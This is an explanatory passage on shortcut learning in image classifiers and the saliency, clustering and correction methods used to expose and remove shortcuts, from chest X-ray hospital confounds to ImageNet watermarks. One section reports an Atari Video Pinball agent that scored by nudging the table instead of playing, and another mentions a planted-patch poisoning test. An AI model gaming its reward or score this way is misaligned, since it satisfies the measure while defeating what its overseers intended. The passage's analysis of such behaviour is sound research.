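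The network's fall from 0.931 on the pooled test to 0.815 at Indiana mostly shows that the pooled test had overstated how well it could recognise pneumonia, not that it did worse at a new hospital. Its 0.815 at Indiana is higher than its score at either training hospital, and higher than the other two networks' scores at Indiana.

### Recognising the hospital

The researchers then trained a separate network to identify which hospital system an image came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.59%).

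Another network correctly identified whether portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, compared with 32.8%), so even a network trained and used at one hospital could use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers. The emergency department's images were also stored with inverted colours and had distinctive text on them, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

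These results show that the cue was available, but not that the pneumonia networks used it. To test that, Zech and colleagues put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai. Overall, 5% of patients in each set had pneumonia, but the split between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
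| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The third column is strong evidence that the pneumonia networks used the hospital of origin. The researchers controlled the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals, and the score rose as that difference grew, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. Ranking by hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76 in the most uneven sets and 0.5 in the balanced one.

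The effect at Indiana is less certain. All four networks trained on uneven sets did worse there than the network trained on the balanced set, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the confidence intervals are wide (0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest score and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced set). In the most uneven sets, nearly all the examples of pneumonia also came from one hospital, which could hurt performance elsewhere even if a network did not use information about which hospital an X-ray came from.

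### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

To find out where in an X-ray the hospital cue lay, the researchers used class activation maps, a method from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. It works for networks that end in a particular way. The last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, which are coarse grids of numbers. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. The network adds up (or averages) each grid, multiplies the result by a weight for the class, and sums over all the grids. If fₖ(x, y) is the value of feature map k at position (x, y), and wₖ is its weight for the class, the class score is

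S = Σₖ wₖ Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ fₖ(x, y)

The order of the two sums makes no difference to the total. Doing the sum over feature maps first gives a value for each position, and these values form the class activation map:

M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y)

Suppose a network has two feature maps with four positions each. The first responds to metal tokens and has a weight of 0.5 for "pneumonia", and the second responds to hazy lung tissue and has a weight of 1.

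| | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature map 1 (token) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Feature map 2 (haze) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Class activation map | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

The score is 0.5 · 4 + 1 · 4 = 6, which is also the sum of the class activation map. The token in the upper right contributes 2 of the 6. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the image and colours it. The result is blurry because this method stops at the last convolutional layer, whereas LRP continues dividing the score down to the pixels.

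*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes the map as a rearrangement of the score rather than independent evidence about the decision, because the map's values add up to the score, apart from a constant that some networks include.

Many networks have further layers between the last feature maps and the score, so they have no single weight wₖ for each map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the weight with an average gradient. For a grid with Z positions, it is

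αₖ = (1/Z) Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ ∂S/∂fₖ(x, y)

and the heatmap is

L(x, y) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ fₖ(x, y))

Taking the maximum with zero removes negative values, which often belong to other classes. In the type of network Zhou and colleagues used, the gradient for a feature map is the same at every position and proportional to wₖ, so Grad-CAM gives the class activation map, up to a constant factor, with its negative values set to zero. Grad-CAM therefore generalises the older method.

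In other networks, averaging the gradients can hide evidence. If a pattern raises the score in one place and lowers it by the same amount in another, its average gradient is zero and it disappears from the map. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) identified this weakness and warned that Grad-CAM may not show the locations a network used.

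### Tokens, corners and edges

Zech and colleagues made class activation maps for 100 NIH images, using the network that identified the hospital rather than one that detected pneumonia. Each map divided the image into a 7 by 7 grid. On average, 35.7 of the 49 squares were each enough to predict NIH with at least 95% certainty, and the corners were especially informative. When the researchers adjusted individual maps to show only the strongest influences, the metal tokens stood out.

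They concluded that networks could identify the hospital without the tokens, because most parts of an image contained some trace of where it came from. That is plausible, since hospitals differ in their scanners and image processing. But each square in the last layer also draws on neighbouring parts of the image, so some squares may have responded to a token outside their own area. Covering the tokens and retesting the network would have been a better check.

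The experiment with uneven pneumonia rates shows that the pneumonia networks used something related to the hospital. The maps show that a different network, trained for a different task, responded to tokens. The paper therefore doesn't show that the pneumonia networks used the tokens. They could have, but they could also have relied on image contrast or the shape of the frame.

*What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, Zech's blog post about the preprint, includes maps of how different parts of an X-ray contributed to the predictions of a network trained on NIH images to predict diseases. The network gave one X-ray a 5% probability of pneumonia, higher than for about 97% of the images in the dataset. The strongest positive contributions came from the lower edges of the image, while two of the most suspicious areas in the lung counted against pneumonia. In another image,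 the word "PORTABLE" and the side markers counted in favour of pneumonia.

This network was trained only on NIH images, so it could not have been relying on differences between hospital systems. Zech suggested that it was recognising portable scanners, but he could not check this fully because the NIH data didn't record which images came from portable machines. The maps in the post are selected examples, and Zech did not report editing the labels or markers to test their effect, as was done with the copyright tag for the horse classifier.

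The maps mainly helped by suggesting specific features to test, and they indicated that masking the tokens alone would probably leave other traces of the hospital. They were not needed to discover that the networks exploited differences between hospitals. Zech and colleagues called the available methods for finding the features behind a prediction "inexact", and gave heatmaps as an example.

Maps could be more useful for finding shortcuts that external tests miss. Hospitals everywhere use portable scanners for very ill patients, so a network that recognises those scanners might do well at a new hospital too. Zech and colleagues gave a similar example with collapsed lungs (pneumothorax), which doctors treat with chest tubes. A network that detects the tube could score well on hospital records but miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

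### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues had used Grad-CAM to find a shortcut in a network that distinguished doctors from nurses. They trained it on the top 250 results for each job from an image search engine. It did well on validation images from the same search engine, but its test accuracy was only 82%. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors.

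The researchers found that 78% of the doctors in the search results were men and 93% of the nurses were women. With those proportions, a classifier that used only gender would have been right for about 85% of images, compared with half if each job had equal numbers of men and women.

The researchers then added female doctors and male nurses to the training data while keeping the number of images per class the same. The retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set. Its heatmaps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and the short sleeves of nurses' uniforms.

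In this case, the map led to the repair. It suggested gender as the cue, the count confirmed the imbalance, and changing the data improved accuracy. Anyone who sorted the 500 training images by gender would also have seen the imbalance, so the map was useful because it suggested what to count.

Turning such maps into an automatic measure of bias has proved harder. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) tested several Grad-CAM-based measures on a dataset of doctors and nurses, and found that imperfect explanations could make an unbiased model look heavily biased.

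### Later evidence on site markers

Zech and several of the same colleagues soon reported a related problem with another diagnosis in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019). In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on confounding factors and failed at new hospitals. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* lists side markers, annotations and image borders among the shortcuts DeGrave and colleagues identified. DeGrave and colleagues also warned that testing on external data is not enough to rule out shortcuts.

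*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) tested the effect of printed markers more directly, using networks that had to recognise frontal X-rays. A network trained on the original images became significantly less accurate when the researchers removed the text from the test images, while networks trained without text still did well. This shows that a network can depend on the text, although recognising the direction of an X-ray is much easier than diagnosing a disease.

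Cancer images provide good evidence that networks still use traces of the site an image came from. *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* (2026) tested three types of network on two kinds of lung cancer. When the training data from a centre included only one kind, the networks rarely misclassified that kind in images from the centre, but made more errors on the other kind. They apparently learned to associate the centre's artifacts with the only label they saw from it.

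The evidence for individual markers is often weaker. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined a model trained on both X-rays and medical text. They attached small classifiers at 17 points in its image network to see where its confidence rose. For collapsed lungs in a Spanish dataset, confidence rose early in the network. Earlier experiments had linked an early rise to patterns spread across the whole image, such as scanner noise. But the images from one manufacturer's scanners also had an "R" marker in the corner, and only four of those in the test set showed a collapsed lung. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from their plots whether the model was using the marker or image-wide patterns.

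Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps can help detect individual errors at a new hospital. They trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on images from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. For each finding, they measured how strongly the heatmap was concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure to the network's confidence never raised the AUC for detecting errors by more than 0.011, and for one network it made detection worse in Hanoi. That network's Grad-CAM maps were nearly always concentrated on the chest, even when its diagnosis was wrong, so a map that highlighted no token or corner gave little reason to trust a particular diagnosis.

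## Clustering heatmaps to find and remove shortcuts

A heatmap explains one prediction, and even a modest benchmark such as PASCAL VOC 2007 contains thousands of photos. Submodular pick, the method for choosing which LIME explanations to read, did not work for images.

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person needs to look at only a few from each group. For example, photos that a classifier recognises by a tag in the corner should have similar heatmaps, even if the photos themselves look quite different.

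### How SpRAy groups heatmaps

SpRAy starts with an LRP heatmap for every photo in a class. It shrinks each map to a 20 by 20 grid by adding up the relevance in each cell, which speeds up the later steps and makes maps of different shapes comparable. The grid size seems to matter little, since Lapuschkin and colleagues got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.

The next step links each map to the k maps most similar to it, where k is the logarithm of the number of maps (about seven for 1,000 maps). The links form a graph, which SpRAy stores in a matrix W with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. A second matrix, D, has each map's number of links on its diagonal. The difference between them is the graph Laplacian:

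L = D − W

To see why this matrix is useful, give every map i a number xᵢ. Then

xᵀLx = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

where the sum is over all linked pairs. The result is zero only if linked maps always have the same number. If the graph consists of two groups with no links between them, each group can have its own number, so there are two independent ways to get zero. The number of zero eigenvalues of L is therefore the number of separate groups. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches one of its eigenvectors, the vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged or reverses.)

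Suppose there are six maps. Three have their relevance on a tag and three on a horse, and each map has links to the other two of its kind, so the graph is two separate triangles. The Laplacian of one triangle has the rows (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). It turns the vector (1, 1, 1) into zero, and it multiplies (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2) by 3. Its eigenvalues are therefore 0, 3 and 3, and those of the whole graph are

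0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3

The jump after the second eigenvalue is called the eigengap, and it indicates two strategies.

Real heatmaps rarely separate so cleanly. If a single link joins the two triangles, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is zero, but the largest gap still comes after the second. The gap shrinks as more links connect the groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L, which allows comparisons between classes with different numbers of photos.

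An ordinary clustering algorithm then uses the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues to assign each map to a group. The algorithm can group maps with strong relevance in one corner, but a person has to look at the photos and recognise a copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues' statement that SpRAy summarises a classifier's strategies "without any human interaction" is therefore true only up to this last step.

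### Tags, hurdles and blue borders

The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps had clear gaps after the third and the fourth. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the four groups mentioned earlier: horse and rider, hurdles, and two for the copyright tag. One tag group contained portrait photos and the other landscape photos, probably because shrinking both to the same square distorts the tag's corner differently. The number of clusters can therefore differ from the number of shortcuts.

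The researchers also clustered the photos and the neural network's heatmaps. In both cases the largest gap between eigenvalues came after the first, which indicates a single group. The tag clusters therefore appeared only in the heatmaps of the classifier that relied on the tag.

SpRAy can also suggest which classes to inspect first. If a class's second eigenvalue is low, its maps nearly split into separate groups. By this measure, "horse" ranked first for the Fisher vector classifier and "boat" second, with a noticeable gap before the next class. Comparing the two models' accuracy would have drawn attention to birds, dogs and sheep instead, because the network was much more accurate on those. The ranking is encouraging, but the researchers had already found the tag and the water in 2016, so this was a test with known answers.

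The aeroplane class was a better test of SpRAy because the researchers had missed its shortcut when they read heatmaps from all 20 classes. They had made each photo square for the neural network by repeating its edge pixels. For an aeroplane in the sky, this usually added plain blue bands at the top and bottom. SpRAy found unusually large gaps between the eigenvalues for this class, and one small cluster of heatmaps showed relevance on the bands.

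They checked the finding by filling the space in other ways. On aeroplane photos, every alternative lowered the average score for "aeroplane". Random noise lowered it most, while plain sky blue lowered it less than a random colour or cropping the photo to a square did. On photos without aeroplanes, noise also lowered the score, but bands of a suitable plain colour raised it. Bands at the top and bottom had a stronger effect than bands at the sides.

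This is good evidence that the network used the padding, because the researchers changed nothing else in the images. It doesn't show that the network relied mainly on the padding, and most of the relevance for aeroplanes lay on the aeroplanes themselves. Lapuschkin and colleagues warned that the network might raise many false alarms if someone pointed a camera at the sky. That is plausible, but they measured changes in the average score, not the rate of false alarms.

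The tag and the padding also suited SpRAy, which compares heatmaps cell by cell, because both stay in roughly the same place from photo to photo. A logo that could appear anywhere would produce heatmaps with little in common, and this form of SpRAy would probably split them among several groups.

### Exploiting the rules of a game

The same paper describes a neural network that had learned to play the Atari game Video Pinball better than people do. Its heatmaps showed no relevance on the flippers. It steered the ball entirely by nudging the table, gently enough to avoid a "tilt", so that the ball repeatedly passed over a scoring switch. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared this to the horse classifier's use of the tag, as behaviour that people might call cheating, though they conceded that it was a clever way to maximise the score. The tag seems to me the worse shortcut, because it predicts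 horses only in one collection of photos, and a classifier that relies on it will make mistakes elsewhere. Nudging does earn points in this game, so the fault, if there is one, lies in using the score as a measure of good pinball. The two cases would become similar only if someone moved the agent to a real table, which would tilt after a few strong shoves.

In Breakout, another Atari game, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Heatmaps showed a network learning a strategy that human players also use. Across six training runs, relevance grew first on the ball, then on the paddle, and later on the edges of the wall, where the network had begun to dig tunnels so that the ball could bounce around behind the wall. But if the trained network lost the ball late in the game with the paddle off to one side, it kept pressing "right" and never launched another ball unless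 a random action intervened. This flaw was not apparent from its high scores, but anyone watching the game could have seen it without a heatmap.

### Searching ImageNet

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many to compare the eigenvalues by eye. Anders, Weber and colleagues therefore gave each class a single score, τ, in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2020; first version December 2019). They divided a class's heatmaps into clusters in several ways, compared the distances between clusters with the spread within them for each division, and averaged the results to get τ. A high τ means the heatmaps fall into distinct groups.

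They applied this to VGG-16, a widely used image network that other researchers had already trained on ImageNet. Among the clusters they examined were these:

| ImageNet class | What the photos in the cluster shared |
| --- | --- |
| Garbage truck | A watermark in the bottom left corner |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the centre |
| Stole (a kind of shawl) | Mannequin heads |
| Mountain bike | A grey border and a watermark |
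| Laptop | The same computer-drawn lid, seen from the same angle |
| Jigsaw puzzle | A pattern of puzzle-piece outlines |
| Swimming trunks | Men's bare upper bodies |

The watermarks and borders are plainly artifacts, but some of the other features are debatable. Puzzle-piece outlines are arguably what makes a picture a jigsaw puzzle. A bare chest is more like the water under a boat, since it accompanies swimming trunks outside ImageNet too. Anders and colleagues acknowledged that whether a feature counts as Clever Hans depends on what an expert expects the model to use.

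The swimming trunks also show why the score cannot replace inspection. Their clusters separated best when the researchers used relevance from a layer inside the network, which suits evidence that changes position and shape, instead of relevance from the pixels. Even then, the two most distinct clusters contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, and the bare chests came third out of 32.

To test the score, Anders and colleagues trained ten networks on handwritten digits. For each network, they coloured a fifth of the training examples of a different digit. They then coloured every validation picture the same way, so a network that had learned the colour as a sign of a 3, for example, would classify many other digits as 3. The score was high for six networks. Five of these were right less than 30% of the time on the coloured pictures, while the colour reduced the sixth's accuracy comparatively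 little. The score also missed a network that often misclassified coloured digits as 8.

On ImageNet, the researchers inspected the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Within the top 20, a higher score was a good predictor of an artifact. In the other two groups it was hardly better than chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes had artifacts. The score is therefore useful for deciding which classes to inspect first, but a low score doesn't rule out an artifact.

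Anders and colleagues tested an existing alternative to SpRAy, Spectral Signatures, which searches a network's internal activations for unusual images. They used small pictures, some of them marked with a grey patch of 3 by 3 pixels. In one dataset, they put the patch on pictures of other things and relabelled them "airplane", as someone sabotaging a model might do. The method found these pictures perfectly (an AUC of 1.0). In the other dataset, the patch appeared only on real airplanes, and the method did no better than guessing (0.5). A patched picture that really shows an airplane does not stand out much from the rest of its class. The researchers did not run SpRAy on the same pictures, so the experiment does not show whether it would have done better.

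### Adding or removing an artifact's direction

Once someone has found an artifact, they can split the photos in a class into two sets, one with the artifact and one without. Anders and colleagues used these sets in a method they called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which comes in two forms.

Each layer of a network turns a photo into a list of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by their activations. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction v, known as a concept activation vector. If v is accurate, moving a photo's activations along it has roughly the same effect on later layers as adding the artifact to the photo.

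Both forms of ClArC then apply the same operation to a photo's activations x:

h(x) = x − (v·x)v + (v·z)v

The second term removes the part of x that lies along v, and the third replaces it with the corresponding part of a reference point z. Projective ClArC removes the artifact by setting z to the average of the photos without it. Augmentative ClArC adds the artifact by setting z to the average of the photos with it.

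Suppose a layer has only two activations, one for evidence of a truck and one for a watermark, and v is (0, 1). Clean photos average (2, 1) and watermarked photos average (2, 5). Projective ClArC turns a watermarked photo at (3, 4) into (3, 1), leaving the truck activation unchanged. Augmentative ClArC turns a clean photo at (3, 1) into (3, 5).

Projective ClArC works poorly when the direction v is badly estimated. If v were (0.6, 0.8), for example, the method would turn the photo at (3, 4) into (1.2, 1.6), removing more than half the truck evidence and leaving some of the watermark.

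Augmentative ClArC continues training the later layers, adding the artifact to a random share of photos from every class so that the artifact no longer predicts any class. Lapuschkin and colleagues had suggested this remedy for the copyright tag in 2016, but Augmentative ClArC can also add the artifact to activations. If an artifact always looks the same, as a watermark does, the researchers can still blend it directly into the photos.

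Projective ClArC adds the operation to the network as an extra layer, so the network needs no further training. But the network also never learns to use better evidence. Anders and colleagues therefore did not expect the network to generalise better, and recommended the method for estimating more fairly how well a network performs without the artifact.

Another drawback, according to Delzer and Bender, is that the extra layer affects every class. Water may be a shortcut for boats but good evidence for lakes, and a single projection removes it for both.

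### What ClArC changed

Some of the original networks trained on the coloured digits were right only 10% of the time when every test picture had the misleading colour. After extra training with Augmentative ClArC, all the networks did nearly as well on these pictures as on the ordinary test, where accuracy was about 99%.

The results on ImageNet were more mixed. The researchers trained VGG-16 further on 100 classes, with artifacts blended into the photos, and compared it with a copy given the same extra training on unaltered photos. To test both networks, they added each artifact to every validation photo. The corrected network did clearly better with the Chinese characters and the puzzle outlines, and slightly better with the mannequin heads. With the outlines, the uncorrected copy's accuracy fell sharply, while the corrected network still classified about half the photos correctly.

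Correction brought little or no improvement for the garbage truck watermark, but adding the watermark had hardly affected the uncorrected copy anyway. The watermark had produced a distinct cluster with strong relevance, so a SpRAy cluster doesn't necessarily mean that a feature can easily mislead the network. The watermark might still have helped the network to recognise garbage trucks when other evidence was weak, which a test on photos of other things wouldn't show.

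Artifacts such as mannequin heads have no fixed shape to blend into images, so in further tests the researchers added the direction v to the activations instead. The corrected networks did much better than the uncorrected ones in these tests, but the researchers had used the same v to correct them. If v represents something other than the intended artifact, a network can pass the test and still use the shortcut. That may have happened with ocarinas (small wind instruments), since the corrected network's heatmaps still showed relevance on parts of the coloured pattern it was supposed to ignore.

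The problem is greater for projective ClArC. Anders and colleagues tried it on a network that classified skin images from ISIC 2019, to suppress the kind of coloured patches that Rieger and colleagues had penalised during training. These are plasters, and they appear only beside harmless moles. The table gives the average probability that the network assigned to each image's correct class and to "melanocytic nevus", the medical name for such a mole:

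| Activations | Correct class | Melanocytic nevus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Plaster direction added | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Plaster direction added, then projected | 0.96 | 0.52 |

The second row is worrying, because a network that treats a plaster as a sign of a harmless mole could miss a cancer. The recovery in the third row is weak evidence that the plaster shortcut is gone, because projection sets the part of the activations along v to a fixed value. It therefore removes whatever the researchers have just added along v, even if v has nothing to do with plasters. Anders and colleagues recognised this and also compared heatmaps, in which relevance moved from the plasters to the moles. Pasting plasters onto images of other skin conditions would have been a more convincing test.

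In a third application, a network classified faces as male or female and relied partly on shirt collars, which were common among the men in the dataset and rare among the women. Projection corrected 8.4% of the men and 3.1% of the women whom the network had misclassified. It also introduced errors for 0.4% of the men and 0.9% of the women whom the network had classified correctly. Because the network had originally classified 94% of the faces correctly, the new errors outnumbered the corrections and overall accuracy fell. The direction for collars apparently also represented uncovered ears, because the same photos often showed both.

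### A comparison of five corrections

Delzer and Bender compared ClArC with other corrections in 2026, under conditions meant to resemble medical imaging. Training data were scarce, the shortcut almost always matched the label, and the validation data had the same bias. Their datasets included synthetic squares and photos of faces. In one face dataset, the task was to recognise smiles, and a watermark was usually bolder on smiling faces. They made two versions of each dataset, with the shortcut distributed symmetrically between the classes in one and unevenly in the other.

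Most of the methods need group labels, which record both the class and the shortcut, such as "smiling, faint watermark". The five methods were:

| Method | How it corrects the model | Group labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) | Gives more weight in training to the groups with the largest errors | Needed |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers of pictures from each group | Needed |
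| Projective ClArC | Removes the shortcut's direction from the activations | Needed |
| Right Reason ClArC | Penalises the model for responding to the shortcut's direction | Needed |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | Adds altered pictures with corrected labels | Not needed |

Right Reason ClArC resembles the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, but it uses a direction v inside the network instead of a mask over the pixels. It penalizes the square of the gradient's component along v. Unlike projection, it can exempt chosen classes from the correction.

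Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation begins with a picture the model has classified, such as an unsmiling face. A generator makes a small, realistic change that reverses the model's prediction. If the change turns up the corners of the mouth, the model relied on sensible evidence. If it only makes the watermark bolder, a teacher who looks at the face will say that the person still isn't smiling. The method then adds the altered picture to the training data with the label "not smiling", so the model has one more example of an unsmiling face with a bold watermark.

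The explanation-based methods, the last three in the table, generally did better than the other two. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation improved performance on new data most consistently, probably because it creates examples for the rarest groups, while the others use only the pictures they are given. Deep Feature Reweighting, for instance, can use only as many pictures from each group as the smallest group contains. If there are four groups and the smallest has five pictures, the last layer is trained on 20.

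The winning method calls for caution for two reasons. Bender led the work that introduced it, so this comparison is not an independent test of that method, although it does test the others outside their original papers. The method also depends on a reliable teacher, which in practice would be a human expert. Experiments can use an unbiased model as the teacher, but someone who already had such a model could use that model directly.

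Delzer and Bender ran each method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. This demands more of SpRAy than finding shortcuts in the horse and aeroplane classes did, because a person can discover a shortcut from a few clear examples, while a correction method needs a label for each picture. SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex or the groups were very unequal in size.

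The way SpRAy builds its graph may partly explain its trouble with small groups. With the 2019 settings, each map in a set of 1,000 links to about seven others. A map in a group of five has only four possible neighbours within the group, so it must also link to maps outside it. Such a group cannot form a separate cluster, however distinctive its maps are. Using fewer neighbours would help, but might split larger groups.

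The rare groups are also the most important for correcting a classifier, because they contain the pictures in which the shortcut and the label disagree. Delzer and Bender saw no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy for labelling these groups, except labelling by hand.

### Removing watermarks from the training data

All of these methods correct a single model. Another model trained later on the same data can learn the shortcut again, and any ClArC direction has to be estimated again because the new network has different activations. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) removed the artifact from the data instead.

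Their method, DictXAI, first learns a dictionary of small pieces from which it can assemble any picture in the collection. For handwritten digits, these are mostly short strokes. It then writes each picture x as a weighted sum of pieces dⱼ plus a remainder r:

x = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + r

The weights α come from Lasso, the type of regression that LIME uses to choose words, so most of them are zero. An attribution method such as LRP can then score the pieces instead of the pixels. Subtracting a piece's term from the sum removes it from the picture. Removing a horizontal bar this way can leave the curve of a 6 behind it largely intact, whereas greying out the same pixels would cut through the digit.

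Schnake and colleagues added a watermark to every 6 in the training data and trained a small network on the result. They removed the pieces whose relevance overlapped most with the watermark, then trained a new network from scratch. In the test pictures, the watermark was equally common on all ten digits. They tried three watermarks:

| Watermark | Share of dictionary removed | Gap to a network trained on clean data |
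| --- | --- | --- |
| Horizontal stripe | 2.8% | 0.7 points |
| Dotted line in varying places | 5.8% | 0.0 points |
| Signature in the corner | 1.0% | 0.2 points |

The dotted line is the most interesting case because its position varied, so a fixed mask or simple crop could not have removed it. Ordinary LRP, which removes pixels, did less well there and had to remove 9.6% of them to reach its best result. Four other methods, including two based on wavelets, failed to improve on the original network for either the stripe or the dotted line. They often distorted the whole picture or left grey patches, which could themselves serve as artifacts.

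These gaps are small, but the experiment made two difficult steps easy. The researchers chose which pieces to remove with a mask that already marked the watermark, as a stand-in for human oversight. The shares in the table are those at which accuracy peaked on test pictures without the spurious correlation, and a developer without such pictures would have to guess when to stop. The digits are also simple, and it may be much harder to find a dictionary that separates a copyright tag from the grass behind it in a photo of a horse.

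## Experiments on whether explanations reveal hidden shortcuts

A heatmap led researchers to the copyright tag in the horse photos, and they confirmed the shortcut by adding and removing tags. Such cases show that heatmaps can reveal shortcuts, but not how often they miss them, because researchers can't report shortcuts they didn't notice. To measure that, researchers need to control what evidence a model uses. In some experiments, they destroy what a model has learned and check whether its heatmaps change. In others, they plant a shortcut in the training data and check whether an attribution method reveals it or a person reading the output notices it.

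### Randomising the weights and the labels

If a heatmap explains a model, it should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests. ("Saliency map" is another name for a heatmap.)

In its first test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down until all the layers were random. After each step, it made a new heatmap of the same picture and compared it with the original heatmap. It also randomised single layers while leaving the others as trained.

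The label test compared heatmaps from two networks, one trained on the true labels and the other on shuffled labels. The second network was trained until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training pictures, which it could do only by memorising them. On new pictures it did no better than guessing. A method that produces the same map for both networks can't be showing how pictures relate to their labels.

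Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each layer as it works backward through the network, which gives crisp maps. Those maps hardly changed however many layers were random, and neither did the maps of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's maps by a Grad-CAM map. With shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

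Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Printed letters have many sharp edges, so such a map would probably outline a copyright tag even if the network had learned nothing.

Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. The other, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the picture. A made-up example with four pixels shows the difficulty:

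| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 3 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient, random network | −1 | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| Brightness × gradient, trained | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Brightness × gradient, random | 0 | 0 | −3 | 1 |

The signs of the scores have reversed, but a heatmap that shows only their size highlights pixels 3 and 4 both times. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same thing in a photo of a bird. When they randomised the layers block by block, the correlation between the new signed scores and the original ones fell to zero almost at once, but the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks.

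This also matters for the horse classifier's heatmaps, because in networks with ReLU units (a common type) and no added constants, LRP's epsilon rule gives the same scores as multiplying gradients by pixel values. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues repeated the weight test with more methods and found that heatmaps from one preset combination of LRP rules hardly changed when they randomized the weights in the upper layers.

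### The reply to the sanity checks

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) objected to using the weight test to rank methods. Several of them had helped develop LRP and so had a stake in the result, but their argument can be checked independently.

The experiments started from a conflict between two kinds of test. One test blurred the 30 regions that a heatmap scored highest and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. The methods that looked worst in the weight test were therefore among the best at finding regions that affected the output.

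Noise partly explains how gradients score on the weight test. A method scores well if its maps change when the model's weights are randomised, but two maps of unrelated random noise also get an excellent score on the usual measure of difference. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so part of their score comes from changes that have nothing to do with the model.

The order of randomisation also matters. If the lower layers of a network do not respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Strong responses in the lower layers also tend to keep a large effect on the output. Suppose one group of units is five times as active as another group of the same size, and its combined effect raises the output of a randomly weighted unit above them. By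 Binder and colleagues' formula, the chance that the weaker group raises it by at least as much is about 6%. In one network with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, randomising a layer left the scores for 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should have changed little.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps changed. They are a weaker defence of Guided Backpropagation, whose maps stayed almost the same even when randomisation had removed everything learned from every layer, including the lower ones. Binder and colleagues accept that randomising a model should affect its explanations, and would keep the check as a yes-or-no test.

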